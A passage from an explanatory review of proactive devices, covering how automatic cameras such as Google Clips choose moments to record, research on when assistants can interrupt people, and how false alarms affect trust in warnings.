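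*AffectCam* (Sas, Frątczak and colleagues, 2013) combined the two approaches by using skin conductivity to select SenseCam photos afterwards. Fourteen people aged 18 to 23 wore the camera and a skin conductivity sensor for at least six hours, which could produce over 700 photos. That evening, each person looked at the four photos from their moments of highest arousal and the four from their lowest, and described what they remembered. The researchers gave one point each for mentioning the event, the place, the time, a thought and an emotion. Descriptions of the high-arousal photos scored over 50 per cent higher on average.

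The moments were often ordinary. One high-arousal photo showed somebody packing up for a meeting, "probably excited about mulled wine". The experiment's design also favours the method, because it compared these photos with the four least exciting of the day, whereas a useful filter has to do better than photos chosen at random. Recall within a few hours doesn't show what people will want to remember in ten years, either. Still, this is better evidence than StartleCam had. Sas and colleagues note that StartleCam's test, in which 11 people heard bursts of sound, did not support the claim that it improves recall.

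The Narrative Clip, a consumer camera from 2014, used a timer. According to the Associated Press article *Narrative Clip logs your life in photos*, it cost $279 and took a photo every 30 seconds, or more than 2,800 a day if worn around the clock. Users could also double-tap the camera to take an extra photo of a special moment. A timer avoids errors in judging which moments matter, but it catches short events only by luck. A three-second laugh has a one in ten chance of being in a photo.

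The Narrative Clip took photos by a preset rule and estimated their salience afterwards. WGBH's *Here are some photos a robot decided I should remember* (2014) explains that software kept the scenes it rated as important and discarded the others. The device's unprompted action was therefore the selection. According to *How the Narrative Clip utterly fails to document my life*, written by an unhappy owner, the company advertised "the small moments that matter the most". That claim is about personal significance, but no selection software could recover a moment that fell between two photos.

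### Frames that look deliberate

Xiong and Grauman (2014), in *Detecting Snap Points in Egocentric Video with a Web Photo Prior*, tried to find video frames that look as though somebody took them on purpose. They collected 130,000 photos from the web, reasoning that people rarely upload a picture they took by accident, and scored each new frame by its resemblance to them:

$$S(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{60}K(x,w_j).$$

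Here $x$ is the frame, $w_1$ to $w_{60}$ are the 60 web photos most similar to it, and $K$ measures similarity after correcting for the poorer quality of wearable cameras. $K$ compares features such as blur and the angles of the main lines. A frame scores well if the horizon is level and the wearer's head was still, almost regardless of the subject.

Xiong and Grauman tested the method on video from head-mounted cameras that four people wore during ordinary activities. Five online workers judged each of 10,000 frames, and 14 per cent were considered deliberate. In one video the share was only 3 per cent, and the method's average precision (roughly, the share of its top-ranked frames that were correct) was 0.07, compared with about 0.03 for a random ranking. In another video, which contained many good portraits, average precision reached 0.69. A low base rate reduces precision here, as it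 does for an assistant.

Xiong and Grauman say that such a frame need not be beautiful or memorable, so a level, sharp picture of a car park would qualify. *Detecting Engagement in Egocentric Video* (Su and Grauman, 2016) focuses more on the individual, using the motion of a wearable camera to detect when its wearer lingers to take a better look at something. Lingering is evidence of interest at the time, but people also linger over things they may not want a picture of, such as bus timetables.

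### How Google Clips scored a moment

Google Clips, which went on sale in February 2018 for $249, was a small square camera that owners could put on a shelf or clip to a chair. It recorded silent videos of about seven seconds. Google intended it for the moments between posed pictures, mainly of children and pets.

*Automatic Photography with Google Clips* (Agarwala, 2018) describes how Google trained the camera. Professional photographers and video editors first picked the best segments from thousands of videos. This gave the team good examples, but they also needed to grade everything between perfect and terrible, so they cut videos into short segments and asked people which of two was better. They collected over 50 million of these comparisons, on clips from over 1,000 videos.

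The team had raters compare clips in pairs because people find it much easier to choose the better of two clips than to give one a number. Raters were very consistent when they compared clips and less so when they scored them. Two people who prefer the same clip may still score it differently, such as 7 and 5 out of 10.

The camera had to do the scoring itself, without overheating or draining its battery. Google had large models on its servers that could recognise over 27,000 kinds of content, such as objects and actions, each with its own label. The photographers chose a few hundred labels that seemed relevant to whether a picture was interesting, and the team added those that correlated best with the ratings. They trained a much smaller model, which could run on the camera, to imitate the large models' confidence in each label.

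A regression turned these confidences into a score for each frame. It was piecewise linear, which means that the effect of a label could change at certain points, so that a second dog might add less than the first. The *moment score* was the average over the frames of a segment. If $x_t$ stands for the label confidences in frame $t$, $f$ for the regression and $n$ for the number of frames, the moment score of segment $A$ is

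$$s(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in A}f(x_t).$$

Agarwala describes the training objective in words: the segment that people preferred should get the higher moment score. A standard way to write such an objective is

$$L=\sum_{(A,B)}\log\left(1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}\right),$$

where $A$ is the preferred segment in each pair. If $s(A)$ is 2 points above $s(B)$, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss $L$. If the scores are equal it adds 0.69, and if $s(A)$ is 2 points below, it adds 2.13. Training adjusts $f$ to make the total as small as possible. Google may have used a variant, but any loss of this type has the same two consequences for what the camera can learn.

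The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The comparisons therefore show which of two clips is better but not whether either is worth keeping, and the team had to set that standard in some other way. Because the raters were judging strangers' videos, the model learned what interests people in general.

Averaging over frames also ignores their order, so a boy who wobbles and then rides away gets the same score as one who rides and then wobbles.

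Google added bonuses for things it knew it wanted, including smiles, pets and faces, especially faces the camera had seen often. A later update added hugs, kisses, jumping and dancing. The bonus for familiar faces was the main way the score accounted for personal significance. Google's help page told owners they could help the camera learn faces faster by taking a portrait of someone or letting it learn from their photo library. A familiar face shows who matters to the owner, but it doesn't distinguish the boy's moment on the bike from any other day.

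Average taste can also be biased towards the people in the training data. Google tested the model on sets of videos balanced by gender and skin tone, but Agarwala admits that such tests can't guarantee fairness. A reviewer for the Daily Herald tried Clips on half a dozen Asian, African American and white children, and it didn't seem to favor any of them.

### When to shoot

Clips spent most of its time in a low-power mode, in which it examined one frame a second. If the frame's quality was above a threshold, the camera switched to 15 frames a second and saved a clip at the first peak in quality. The threshold depended on how much the camera had recently shot. The camera also grouped similar moments and limited the number of clips from each group, so that an hour of play with building blocks would not fill the whole session.

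A threshold that moves with recent shooting works even though the scores have no natural zero, but it makes the camera's standard relative. *The UX of AI* lists "Don't go too long without capturing something" among the principles behind the selection. During a dull hour, a camera built on this principle will record the least dull moments. In Google Design's *Control and Simplicity in the Age of AI*, Gabe Clapper, who led the design of Clips, describes an early user who ran the camera while washing the dishes and got back a loop of himself scrubbing a pan.

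The camera was designed to save more clips than it would show. Before transferring them to the phone, it compared all the clips from the session and sent only the best and least repetitive. Because it had already recorded each moment, it could wait for better evidence and judge the clip an hour later without losing anything. But it could choose only from the clips it had initially saved.

### What the designers changed

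The team first assumed that the model would learn from footage they found beautiful. They hired a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine arts photographer, and talked about lighting and storytelling. According to *The UX of AI*, it helped a great deal to teach the model what to ignore, such as the inside of a pocket, a finger over the lens or a shaking picture. Almost everybody agrees that these shots are worthless, so rejecting them doesn't require deciding whose interest counts.

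The team also began showing owners more clips than the designers thought ideal. Clapper describes this as a choice between precision, the share of the camera's clips that people want, and recall, the share of wanted moments that it catches. The team chose a low threshold and let owners swipe away what they didn't want. They found that seeing some of the weaker clips also gave people a better idea of what the camera was looking for. Owners could choose a low, medium or high capture rate, much like the slider in Lumière.

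The designers also added a shutter button and a live preview on the phone. Clapper admits that this seemed to compromise the purpose of the product, which was to get people out from behind the lens. But being able to take over reassured people who worried that the camera would miss something important. On its help page, Google says that Clips gets "more" but not "all", and recommends the shutter button for any moment the owner definitely wants.

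This division of labour was sensible, because people know in advance that they will want a photo of the candles on the cake, and the camera can capture the moments nobody planned. But it makes the camera less useful, since the owner still has to photograph whatever matters most.

### What reviewers found

Eadicicco (2018), in *Google's Tiny New Camera Uses AI to Become Your Personal Photographer*, used Clips for a week in a home with two cats. Only one of the 70 clips it recorded automatically showed an empty frame. Sean Hollister was less happy with his 500 clips. Peters (2019), in *Google Clips is dead*, quotes him as finding "maybe a dozen I truly loved enough to share", a finding MobileSyrup attributes to the technology site CNET. TechRadar's *Google Clips review* called the results "way more 'miss' than 'hit'".

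Hollister loved 12 of the 500 clips, or 2.4 per cent. By Horvitz's rule, a camera with that record is worth using if one loved clip is worth more than about 41 times the trouble of discarding a bad one. For the parent of a small child, it could well be. But the trouble adds up, since watching 500 seven-second clips takes 58 minutes, or almost five minutes for every clip that Hollister loved.

Counting the other 488 clips as errors would be unfair, because Google showed extra clips on purpose and "loved enough to share" is a high standard that many people's own photos would do badly by. *The UX of AI* shows a new parent's gallery with two dozen nearly identical pictures of one baby. The statistic also leaves out good moments that Clips missed, because it kept no record of what it didn't capture.

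### Why Clips failed

Google removed Clips from its online store in October 2019, about 20 months after it went on sale, and ended software support on 31 December 2021. The company confirmed the withdrawal to reporters, but the explanations in the press were mostly the reporters' own.

One criticism is that Clips looked for the wrong thing. Scientific American's *The "Clips" Camera Just Might Be the Weirdest Product Ever* observed that it waited for happy faces and tended to avoid anyone sad, angry, bored or crying. Many parents would later treasure a picture of a child whose ice cream has just fallen on the floor, but the camera's scoring worked against it. Google was planning a setting that would make the camera watch for changes of expression instead. The criticism is strong because it follows from the camera's design, including the bonus for smiles. But it can't explain everything, since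 many of the moments parents want do involve smiling children.

Placement is at least as good an explanation. Clips worked best three to eight feet from its subject, and Eadicicco's biggest struggle was finding surfaces that were close enough to her cats and at the right angle. The battery lasted about three hours, so owners also had to guess when something would happen, even though the camera was supposed to relieve them of anticipating good moments. Even the best scoring model would not have helped if the lens was pointing the wrong way. Eadicicco also found it difficult to think of occasions when Clips was better than taking out her phone.

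Either the camera's placement or its model could explain reviewers' disappointment. To find out which, one could film continuously from the same shelf and let the owner choose favourites from the whole recording. Finding only a dozen would mean the placement was at fault, while finding a hundred would mean the model was. Reviewers couldn't do this with Clips alone because it discarded most of its footage.

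The price discouraged buyers, most of whom already had a good camera in their phones. Scientific American called $250 steep for a "one-trick pony" and predicted a flop. The price doesn't explain why Hollister loved so few of the clips, but it made the other faults harder to accept, since people would tolerate getting one good moment a month from a $30 camera.

The evidence for unease is weaker. PetaPixel's *Google Quietly Discontinues its AI-Powered 'Clips' Lifelogging Camera* lists privacy concerns among the reasons, and The Next Web's *RIP Clips* (2019) suggests that families didn't warm to a camera that took pictures on its own, though its writer admits to guessing. Clips kept every recording on the device until the owner chose to save it, which should have eased worries about Google but not a visitor's discomfort. Neither article cites a survey of people who decided against buying the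 camera.

The narrow range of useful placements probably did the most damage, along with a price that only frequent use could justify. A better model of the owner's interests would have improved the clips but would not have made people remember to set up the camera.

### Narrower triggers

Google meanwhile applied some of the same technology to a much easier problem. *Take Your Best Selfie Automatically, with Photobooth on Pixel 3* (Shiee and Agarwala, 2019) describes a mode in the camera app of Google's Pixel 3 phone. The user presses the shutter button once, and the phone then takes pictures whenever the people in view look good. Photographers helped choose five expressions that trigger a picture: smiles, tongues out, puckered lips, puffed cheeks and surprise. A later version added kisses, using an adapted form of the Clips model.

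Photobooth first rejects frames with closed eyes, talking or motion blur. It scores the rest on expressions and kisses combined, with more weight on faces in the foreground. It holds recent frames in a short buffer and saves one only if it scores higher than the frames that follow it. The delay is short enough that people still feel the phone is reacting to them. A bar on the screen grows as the score rises, so people can see what the phone is responding to and pull a better face.

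Nearly everything that was uncertain for Clips is settled before Photobooth starts. The user has chosen the time, pointed the camera and shown that they want a picture. The people in front of the lens can usually see themselves on the screen, so acceptability is much less of a problem. They are also trying to look good, so what is generally interesting and what the owner wants are nearly the same. The phone chooses only the exact instant. Photobooth also costs nothing extra and needs no shelf, so comparing it with Clips can't establish which of Clips' faults was decisive.

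Recent wearable cameras have narrowed the problem in another way, by relying on simple measurements. Meta's Oakley Meta Vanguard, a pair of sports glasses released in 2025, can be paired with a compatible Garmin device to record video clips automatically at distance milestones or when heart rate, speed or elevation increases. If the wearer switches this on, the glasses follow preset rules, such as recording a clip at the tenth kilometre. These triggers suit sports, where a fast descent is often worth filming and runners who have just finished a hard climb may well want the view, but they would be a poor guide to what to film at a birthday party.

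*HeartbeatCam* (Zhou and Dana, 2026) applies StartleCam's idea to a different purpose, helping people in therapy remember what caused their stress between sessions. In this research prototype, a watch measures the variation in the intervals between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. When the reading over 25 seconds drops more than 1.5 standard deviations below the wearer's one-week baseline, a pair of glasses takes a photo and records three seconds of sound. The glasses do this at most once a minute, and the wearer can pause the system with a double tap.

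This trigger may fire often. If the standard deviation is calculated from the 25-second readings, and those readings follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of readings in an ordinary week would count as stress, or more than an hour's worth in 16 waking hours. Zhou and Dana acknowledge that exercise, a change of posture and coffee can also affect the signal, and they plan to add other sensors. So far they have shown the prototype to two mental health professionals but haven't tested it with people in therapy.

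The app waits a day before it shows the wearer a photo, to avoid adding to the stress. One of the professionals worried that a therapist might later believe the device's record over the client's own account of what was stressful. The record is a rough estimate of personal significance, which only the client knows directly.

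## Interruptibility: whether now is a good time

A camera can take a picture without disturbing anyone, but a device that speaks or shows a message takes up some of a person's attention. It first has to estimate how interruptible the person is at that moment.

Interruptibility is different from need. A man arguing with his bank on the phone may badly need the reference number his assistant has just found in his email, but he can't listen to the assistant and the bank at once. An hour later, he has time to talk but needs nothing. In Horvitz's rule, need raises the expected benefit of speaking, while low interruptibility raises the disruption it causes.

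A programmer's errors can be a sign that they need help and also that now is a bad time to interrupt them. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a tool that withholds suggestions when a programmer makes many errors, corrects them often or types fast, because these are signs of low interruptibility. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that offers help as soon as a program fails with an error. The two designs are compatible, since somebody who has just run a program has stopped typing to look at the result.

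### Office workers and simple sensors

In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict interruptibility from what was happening in an office. They put cameras and microphones in the offices of four senior administrative staff and recorded 602 hours. About twice an hour, a computer prompted each person to rate their interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues published the first results in 2003 in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, and Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues gave a fuller account under the same title in 2005.

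The staff were present for 672 of these prompts, and 32 per cent of the ratings were 5s. The researchers assigned a quarter of those 5s themselves, in 54 cases where the person clearly heard the question but didn't reply within 30 seconds, usually because they were on the phone or had a visitor. Treating silence as a 5 was a reasonable guess, but it produces some of the link between talking and low interruptibility that the study found.

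The researchers then asked 40 observers to watch the 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt and guess the rating. On the full scale the observers were right 31 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 29 per cent they would have got by always guessing 5. When they only had to separate the 5s from the other ratings, they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 71 per cent they would have got by never guessing 5. Longer clips did not help, and the most confident observers were no more accurate than the others. Observers overestimated how interruptible the person had reported being in about half of all guesses, and underestimated it in only 19 per cent. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt may be biased towards thinking they can.

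To find out which sensors would be worth building, the team had people watch the recordings and note 24 things that a sensor might detect, such as typing, a phone call or an open door. A statistical model based on these notes predicted whether a rating was a 5 with 82 per cent accuracy, while never predicting a 5 would have been right 68 per cent of the time. The 30 most informative measurements all concerned talking or the telephone, so a microphone could capture much of the useful information.

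The comparison with human observers favours the model because it had learned from ratings by the same four people and used up to five minutes of data from before each prompt, whereas the observers were strangers who saw 30 seconds at most. The model was still wrong almost one time in five. Fogarty and colleagues sensibly recommend that devices use such estimates to avoid the worst moments and otherwise approach gradually, as people do when they look in at a colleague's door and wait for eye contact.

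### Waiting for a break

A device can use a microphone to detect that somebody is busy, but if it has a message to deliver, it also has to find a better moment. Much of the research suggests using *breakpoints*, the natural pauses between finishing one part of a task and starting the next. ADAPT Centre's *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?* gives the example of somebody who has just finished reading a passage.

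Shamsi Iqbal, Brian Bailey and colleagues supplied the main evidence for this idea in 2005, when they found that mental workload falls at the boundaries between tasks (cited in Kuo, Chen and colleagues, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 2026). Iqbal and Bailey later tested software that held notifications until a break, and found that people were less frustrated than when notifications arrived immediately. According to *When2Talk* (2026), interrupting people in the middle of an activity rather than at a boundary can also lead to more errors and anxiety, and make the activity take longer.

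*Souffleur* (2026) describes a theory in which a suspended goal fades from memory while a person's attention is elsewhere, so the person has to recall it before going on. This would explain why interruptions are less disruptive at a boundary between tasks, where there is less to recall. People also resume work faster if they are warned before the interruption or rehearse the goal. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10 to 15 minutes after an interruption to a bug fix and 30 to 60 minutes after one to architecture or security work. It also cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones, so people may still be interrupted when an assistant stays silent.

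### A speaker in a dormitory room

A smart speaker has less information than office software about whether someone can be interrupted, because it can't detect when they have finished a document. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, put speakers in 20 dormitory rooms in South Korea, each shared by two students. For a week the speakers asked, "Is now a good time to talk?" The students answered yes or no and described what they were doing, which gave 3,500 usable answers.

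The researchers deliberately did not specify what the speaker would talk about. They told the students to imagine a useful service that would take several turns of conversation, such as reordering toilet paper. A "yes" therefore measures interruptibility fairly directly, because it depends little on whether the student needed the service.

The speaker asked at random times or when a camera detected a large movement, with at least 15 minutes between questions. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

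| Activity | Asked at random | Asked after movement |
|---|---|---|
| Working or studying | 18% | 53% |
| Playing video games | 34% | 73% |
| Watching videos | 72% | 63% |
| Resting | 83% | 96% |
| Browsing or using a phone | 92% | 91% |
| About to leave the dormitory | 38% | 37% |

All of these people were at home, and several of the activities are leisure, but the share willing to talk ranged from under a fifth to over nine-tenths, depending on the activity. A speaker that treats everyone at home in the evening as available would often be wrong, especially about people who are studying, but also about gamers.

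Students who were working said yes much more often, on average, after a movement, but the rate depended on the kind of movement. 73 per cent of them said yes when it was part of somebody's arrival or departure, but only 33 per cent did when it was another change of activity, such as sitting down at the desk. Movement made no difference for students who were on their way out. The camera only compared two blurred photos taken three seconds apart, so it could not distinguish a student coming in, which is a good moment to speak, from one going out, which usually isn't. Some of the movement figures are based on few answers, including only 22 for video games.

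How the speaker interrupted people also mattered. In a pilot test, it startled one student when it suddenly began to talk, so the researchers added a soft chime and switched to a speaker with a gentler sound.

### Programming assistants that speak first

Programming suits this research because the computer can detect many of the breaks in the work. For *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 assistant that could send messages or edit code without being asked. It could step in at six kinds of moment, such as when the programmer ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment or did nothing for 30 seconds. Eighteen computer science students each did one task with an assistant that only answered requests and two with versions that could step in.

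These versions intervened 398 times. The students engaged with 53 per cent of the interventions, ignored or missed 35 per cent, and found 12 per cent disruptive. They engaged most after pasting code (73 per cent), writing a comment (69 per cent) or running the program (67 per cent). They ignored about half the messages that arrived at the end of a block of code, although that also looks like a natural break. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and offered further help, so they were not worth reading even at a good moment.

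Comments also caused false alarms, because some students used them as notes to themselves. Idleness was an even worse cue. Pu and colleagues had expected idle students to have attention to spare, but the students said they were usually thinking at those times, and they preferred to ask for help themselves if they got stuck.

Pu and colleagues' figures suggest that proactive help was most likely to disrupt students who were planning, reading or tidying code. These activities made up about 30 per cent of interactions but 58 per cent of disruptions. This fits the finding about idleness, because people who are planning or reading type little but may be concentrating hard. Debugging was a good time to step in, with 26 per cent of interactions and only 7 per cent of disruptions. Pu and colleagues conclude that help was most disruptive while students were writing code they had already planned, because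 18 disruptions occurred then and only 4 during debugging. But writing planned code accounted for 38 per cent of all interactions and 33 per cent of disruptions, so its disruption rate was about average.

Chen and colleagues varied how often an assistant made suggestions. Sixty-one students spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 with one of three assistants that also made suggestions unprompted. One assistant waited at least 20 seconds between sets of three suggestions. Students passed 18 per cent more of the tests with it than with the chatbot, and 90 per cent of them preferred it. A more persistent version waited only 5 seconds and made five suggestions at a time. It still raised the share of tests passed by 12 per cent, but only 45 per cent preferred it. Students opened 9.5 of its suggestions per task, compared with 6.4 of the slower assistant's, but copied fewer into their code.

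These figures come from the preprint. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* gives 65 participants and 47 per cent for the version published in 2025, which hardly changes the result. A more serious problem is that the ordinary chatbot could not read the students' code, so some of the gain probably came from giving the assistant access to it. The comparison between the patient and persistent versions is fairer, although they differed in the number of suggestions as well as their timing.

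Kuo and colleagues tested the timing of an experimental assistant's offers to improve code quality. Fifteen professional developers used the assistant for five days on their own projects in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. The assistant made 229 offers across three stages of work.

| Stage of work | Offers | Developer opened the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a commit, when a developer records a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% |
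| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% |
| After rejecting an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 per cent of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one compared them to advertising. But another developer was "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" just after a commit. The difference in how often developers opened offers after commits and after ambiguous requests is too small to mean much, since two more opened offers would have closed it.

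Kuo and colleagues attribute the pattern to breaks in the work, but the offers also differed in content. The assistant proposed a review after a commit, but after a rejection it proposed more of what the developer had just turned down. People might well dislike the second kind of offer at any time. The rates stayed steady over the five days, which the researchers take as a sign that the offers kept their appeal. But the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8, and the developers who liked the offers least may have stopped first.

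### A few words in the ear

*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words to the wearer through a headset that leaves the ears open. This seems to conflict with the main finding of the office study, that people who are talking should be left alone, but the whispers are meant to be a small enough interruption to be worthwhile.

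It uses two language models. A small one follows the transcript and decides, at each silence, whether the wearer needs help. If so, it activates a larger one, which either writes the whisper or cancels it. In recordings of mock job interviews with 1,324 turns, the small model activated the larger one 222 times, and the larger one whispered 101 times. A small model with no record of earlier whispers activated the larger one 530 times, because it tended to trigger the same help again.

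Fifteen people tried the system. They studied a page of background information for a few minutes and then answered questions about it in conversation. They got 37 per cent right without help, 87 per cent with LlamaPIE and 89 per cent with a chatbot they could consult. Without help, they took 3.3 seconds on average to start answering, compared with 4.9 with LlamaPIE's whispers and 13.4 with the chatbot. On a five-point scale of disruption, they rated the chatbot 4.7 and LlamaPIE 2.4.

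Whispering without being asked had the real advantage that people didn't have to stop to type a question. The experiment is weaker evidence about timing, because no version whispered at badly chosen moments. The conversations also consisted of questions that people were likely to need help with, so deciding when to whisper was much easier than it would be at an ordinary dinner. Only the wearers rated the disruption, so the effect on the people they were talking to is unknown.

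### A test in which adapting did not help

In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people short videos in which a synthetic voice interrupted somebody playing Tetris, and varied the timing of the interruptions. An adaptive agent spoke during lulls that viewers in earlier research had judged suitable. A fixed agent spoke about four seconds after its cue, and the researchers made sure that it missed the lulls.

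People rated the adaptive agent's timing no better than the fixed agent's (2.2 versus 2.3 out of 5). They rated the way it asked as less appropriate (2.2 versus 2.8) and considered the agent less competent and dependable. The appropriateness rating is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two wordings for that item, one asking whether the question was appropriate and the other whether it was disruptive. The lower competence rating comes from a separate questionnaire, so this discrepancy doesn't affect it.

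The result is weak evidence against breakpoints. The adaptive agent also changed its wording, asking "Got any pets?" where the fixed agent might ask "Do you have any cats or dogs?", and it sometimes spoke faster or began with "hey" or "excuse me". Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, and suggest that the agent seemed inconsistent. The participants were also spectators, who the office study found are poor judges of interruptibility. Finally, the player gained nothing from discussing pets in the middle of a game, and waiting for a lull could only make the questions less disruptive, not useful. The programming assistants offered more useful help, which may be why good timing made a visible difference there.

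### What the measures capture

Asking people directly, as the office and dormitory studies did, comes closest to measuring interruptibility. But the question is also an interruption, and the busiest people may not answer it. Dropping the unanswered questions would make people look more available than they are, so Cha and colleagues followed up with students who had been in the room but had not answered.

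Response delay is easier to record but harder to interpret. LlamaPIE's users answered fastest without help, when most of their answers were wrong. Kuo and colleagues found that developers took 45 seconds to respond to code when the assistant had started the conversation and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. The researchers see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But the difference is weak evidence about the effect of timing, because the kind of help also differed. Example snippets that developers had to adapt made up 42 per cent of the replies to their own requests, compared with 15 per cent in the conversations the assistant started, where ready-made changes were more common. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for matched pairs on sessions they had drawn at random.

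Interruptions can do harm without making a task take longer. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, students took about 17 minutes per task, with no significant difference between assistants. Yet they rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 for the assistant that only answered requests, and at 3.8 and 4.6 for the two that started interactions themselves. *Souffleur* cites research in which people finished interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort, perhaps because they hurried to make up for the interruption.

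Whether a user accepts a suggestion depends on how much they need help and how good the help is, as well as on whether it is a good time to interrupt. The acceptance rate is also a share of the suggestions made, so a device can raise it by making fewer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a system whose acceptance rate rose from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent when it delayed its code suggestions in response to feedback. That is a large improvement for anyone tired of bad suggestions, but if the delay had reduced 1,000 suggestions to 200, the number accepted would have fallen from 49 to 37. To judge such a system, we need to know how many useful suggestions it held back as well as its acceptance rate.

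### From offices to homes and wearables

In both offices and homes, people who are absorbed in something mostly don't want to talk, and they are more willing when they have just arrived or finished. The cues to these states transfer less well between settings. Stillness probably means that a programmer at a keyboard is thinking, but that a student on a bed is resting and happy to talk. Conversation was the best sign of low interruptibility in the office, but LlamaPIE is useful only during conversation.

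Homes also have fewer clear boundaries between activities. A commit is an exact record that a developer has finished something, but nothing comparable marks the end of an argument or the moment a baby falls asleep. A speaker would have to infer these from sound or video, and would have more chances to get them wrong. The evidence from homes is also narrow. Cha and colleagues studied students who each had one roommate and no children, and who had agreed to answer questions all week. In a family, the speaker would interrupt everyone within earshot.

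People take wearable devices into places where a badly timed remark can be dangerous. *Souffleur* describes an on-road study in which drivers' interruptibility depended on how demanding both the drive and the voice task were. Most drivers coped by slowing down or paying less attention to the voice. A device that measured only whether the driver answered would record many of these moments as successes, even though the driver had to change how they drove.

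The length of the interaction also matters. Koh, Lee and colleagues, who study smart speakers that offer language lessons of three to ten minutes, point out that researchers know less about good moments for interactions longer than a minute. A student who has just come in may have time to hear that the toilet paper is running out, but not to take a ten-minute Spanish lesson.

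## False alarms and missed events

A device can choose a good time to speak and still be wrong most of the times it acts. The assistant whose owner wanted action at 1 moment in 100 was wrong about 85 per cent of the times it acted, and this share rises when the wanted moments are rarer. Suppose a household device checks once a minute whether someone wants it to act, and they do at 1 moment in 1,000. It acts at 95 per cent of those moments and at 1 per cent of the others. It makes the right choice about 99 per cent of the time, but about 91 per cent of its actions are wrong.

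In a 16-hour day it makes 960 checks. Someone wants it to act at about one of them, and it usually does. At the other 959, it makes nearly ten mistakes. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of wanted moments that the device catches and $f$ its error rate at the others, the share of its actions that people want is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.087,$$

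or about 9 per cent. Catching every wanted moment would barely help, since the share would still be only 9.1 per cent. The error rate at the other moments matters far more.

| Error rate when nobody wants action | Wrong actions per day | Share of actions that people want |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

The device has to cut its errors to a tenth of what they were to be right half the time, and to about a hundredth to be right nine times in ten. This is hard for software that uses sound and video to infer what people want, especially as current language models tend to act too often.

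Even so, when the device acts, the chance that somebody wants it to is 87 times higher than at an average moment. By Horvitz's rule, its actions are worthwhile on average if a wanted action does at least 10.5 times as much good as an unwanted one does harm. That ratio is plausible for a warning about a smoking pan but not for most news.

Designers of safety alarms often set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation sets off the alarm. They accept that most alarms will be false because a miss could be disastrous. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) call this the fail-safe approach in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Whether it makes people safer depends on how they respond to the alarms.

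### How people respond to errors

Most of the evidence comes from studies of drivers and machine operators. In these studies, a false alarm is a warning about something that isn't happening. An accurate warning that nobody wanted does not count as one.

Joachim Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, taking silence to mean that all is well. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the two are somewhat independent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. But strong reliance is also risky, because if the device misses a fire, a cook who has stopped looking at the stove is worse off than one who never had a device.

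Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, tested 110 people's compliance with warnings in a driving simulator. Most drivers got a warning 15 seconds before an ambulance or police car was due to pass them, but sometimes no vehicle came. At the third warning, drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds to move over after the vehicle came into view, while those who had received at least one false warning took 18.3 seconds. This gap is a little less than one standard deviation, so the paper's effect size of 2.68 is much too high. At the second warning, a single earlier false alarm had made no significant difference. At the third, drivers who had received two false alarms were slower than those who had received one, but this could be chance.

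Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found a more drastic effect when they played short dashcam videos to drivers and measured how fast the drivers spotted hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 80 per cent had beeps. The beeps made drivers faster, even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard began to appear. In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard, and some of these had beeps too. The beeps no longer helped drivers spot real hazards, even in a group for whom 80 per cent of the beeps were correct.

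The drivers already found about 93 per cent of the hazards without help, so they had little room to improve. The second experiment also made hazards less common, which may have changed how people watched. Even so, the result is a bad sign for the household device, because only 9 in 100 of its actions are right.

Other studies are more reassuring. Weibull and colleagues cite two in which drivers hardly changed their behaviour when fewer than half the warnings were false. In one, drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour when over 60 per cent of warnings were false, but drivers over 60 did not. Song and Wolfe cite police records showing that cars with collision warnings crash less often, even though emergencies are so rare that few warnings come before a near-collision. They suggest that the number of false alarms may explain why the findings conflict, since their participants heard at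 least 20 in a session and those in several earlier studies heard 8 or fewer.

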